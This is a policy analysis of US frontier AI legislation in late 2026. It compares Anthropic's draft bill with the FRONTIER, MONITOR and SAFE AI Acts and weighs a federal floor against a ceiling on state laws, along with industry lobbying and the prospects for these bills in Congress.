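Anthropic's draft bill accepted incident reports, outside evaluators and a way to block dangerous models, but it would have prohibited any federal agency or officer from halting a model on its own authority, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Critics attacked the draft's requirement for a judge, which would also stop agencies from acting alone. The FRONTIER Act had a related provision before Anthropic's draft became public. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the act's emergency procedure as the only way for federal officials to restrict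 a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, interprets the Anthropic draft as an attempt to protect the company from a capricious government. This seems right but incomplete, and it suggests that Anthropic wanted predictability more than a return to the rules of 2023. But predictability and weak regulation are hard to separate here, because a government that must persuade a judge before it acts is easier to predict but also less able to stop a model quickly.

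Other developers have done less to obtain fixed rules. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with Trump in September relied mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). It did not replace the government's discretion with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by Hashim, Irwin and Ford, reports that in early December the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois legislators had to debate and pass a law to require much the same thing, and they gave companies until 2028.

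### Three bills that leave stronger state laws alone

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override a stronger state law, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | Distinctive power | Status |
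|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Revision of a bill from July |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Approval before any release | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

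The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. It would let the government set safety standards for models and make developers liable when a model does something unintended that affects other people. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy says there that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Obernolte, who had pressed for a ceiling, has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

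The timing of the SAFE AI Act shows one advantage of a floor. The Commerce Secretary's power to order a halt in an emergency would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, its ordinary duties would begin around September 2028. Under a floor, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would continue to apply in the meantime. A ceiling that displaced them at once would leave developers with fewer duties for a year and a half, and the industry could use that time to seek a further delay.

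A federal floor also keeps state laws in force if a later administration loses interest in enforcing the federal one. Suppose three states and Congress all require incident reports. A future administration could leave the federal office without staff, but developers would still have to report to the states. Under a ceiling, the same cut would end effective enforcement everywhere. A single federal law is hard to repeal outright, so the greater danger to a national ceiling is probably weak enforcement.

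Even a strict ceiling could become too weak. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If it did, a floor and a ceiling would at first require nearly the same things. But after the next unexpected incident, states could respond under a floor, while under a ceiling they would have to wait for Congress. Hashim makes this objection to Anthropic's draft, which would displace the state frontier laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or safe models.

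### Developers and their political committees

Developers' statements on preemption often depend on how strong the national law would be. In June, according to AFP, Anthropic wrote that states should keep all their lawmaking power unless Congress passed a strong law. Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden the three state frontier laws. After the draft leaked, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should displace state safety laws only with a very strong national standard. He also said, in the statement that thezvi reproduces, that Anthropic would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down a model. Amodei's November proposal leaves states even more freedom.

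Anthropic has stated the same principle throughout, but its draft did not meet it. The company said it would accept the worked example's strict ceiling, then circulated a draft closer to the weak one. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but still weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

OpenAI presents its support for state laws as temporary, until Congress adopts a national standard. That leaves open whether it would accept a federal minimum that states such as California could exceed, which would give it less of the uniformity it has asked for since 2025. CCIA, which represents a wider group of technology companies, is clearer about its aim. Schruers told the panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective". He said the industry wants a harmonised national approach, but the three current bills would not guarantee one.

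Political committees funded by people in the industry disagree more openly. Leading the Future campaigns for one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI's president donates to the network with his own money, but this is still awkward because the company has supported several of those laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which opposes preemption unless Congress adopts stronger safeguards. Many safety advocates later thought Anthropic's own draft would give up state laws for safeguards that were too weak, which is the kind of trade the group opposes. Meta has funded its own committees to influence state elections.

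The spending has not yet produced a ceiling. Fiefia beat a senator whom Leading the Future supported, and the House bill closest to the industry's position now contains a floor. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what donors spent in the 2026 midterms, so the committees may have more influence later. But committees on both sides will be spending, and voters have become much more interested in the subject since Leading the Future began.

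#### The next Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A new federal ceiling on state AI rules will have trouble getting past their leaders. Ted Lieu, who will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House, accepts that federal rules may displace some state ones but would reject a bill that made the federal rules a ceiling (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that preemption is basically ruled out for the rest of this Congress too.

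A floor faces a different obstacle, because Trump could veto any of the three bills. He wants what the White House in March called a "minimally burdensome national standard". If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators might have to join every Democrat. Maloy is so far the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills.

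California's legislature returns on 7 December to recommendations that would let the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency and limit how much computing power companies use to have AI do AI research. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act on them. If these become law, developers will have a much stronger reason to want a national ceiling on state rules than SB 53 gave them. They will also need Congress to cancel California's new powers soon after an election in which AI and data centres weighed heavily with more than half of voters, according to an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues.
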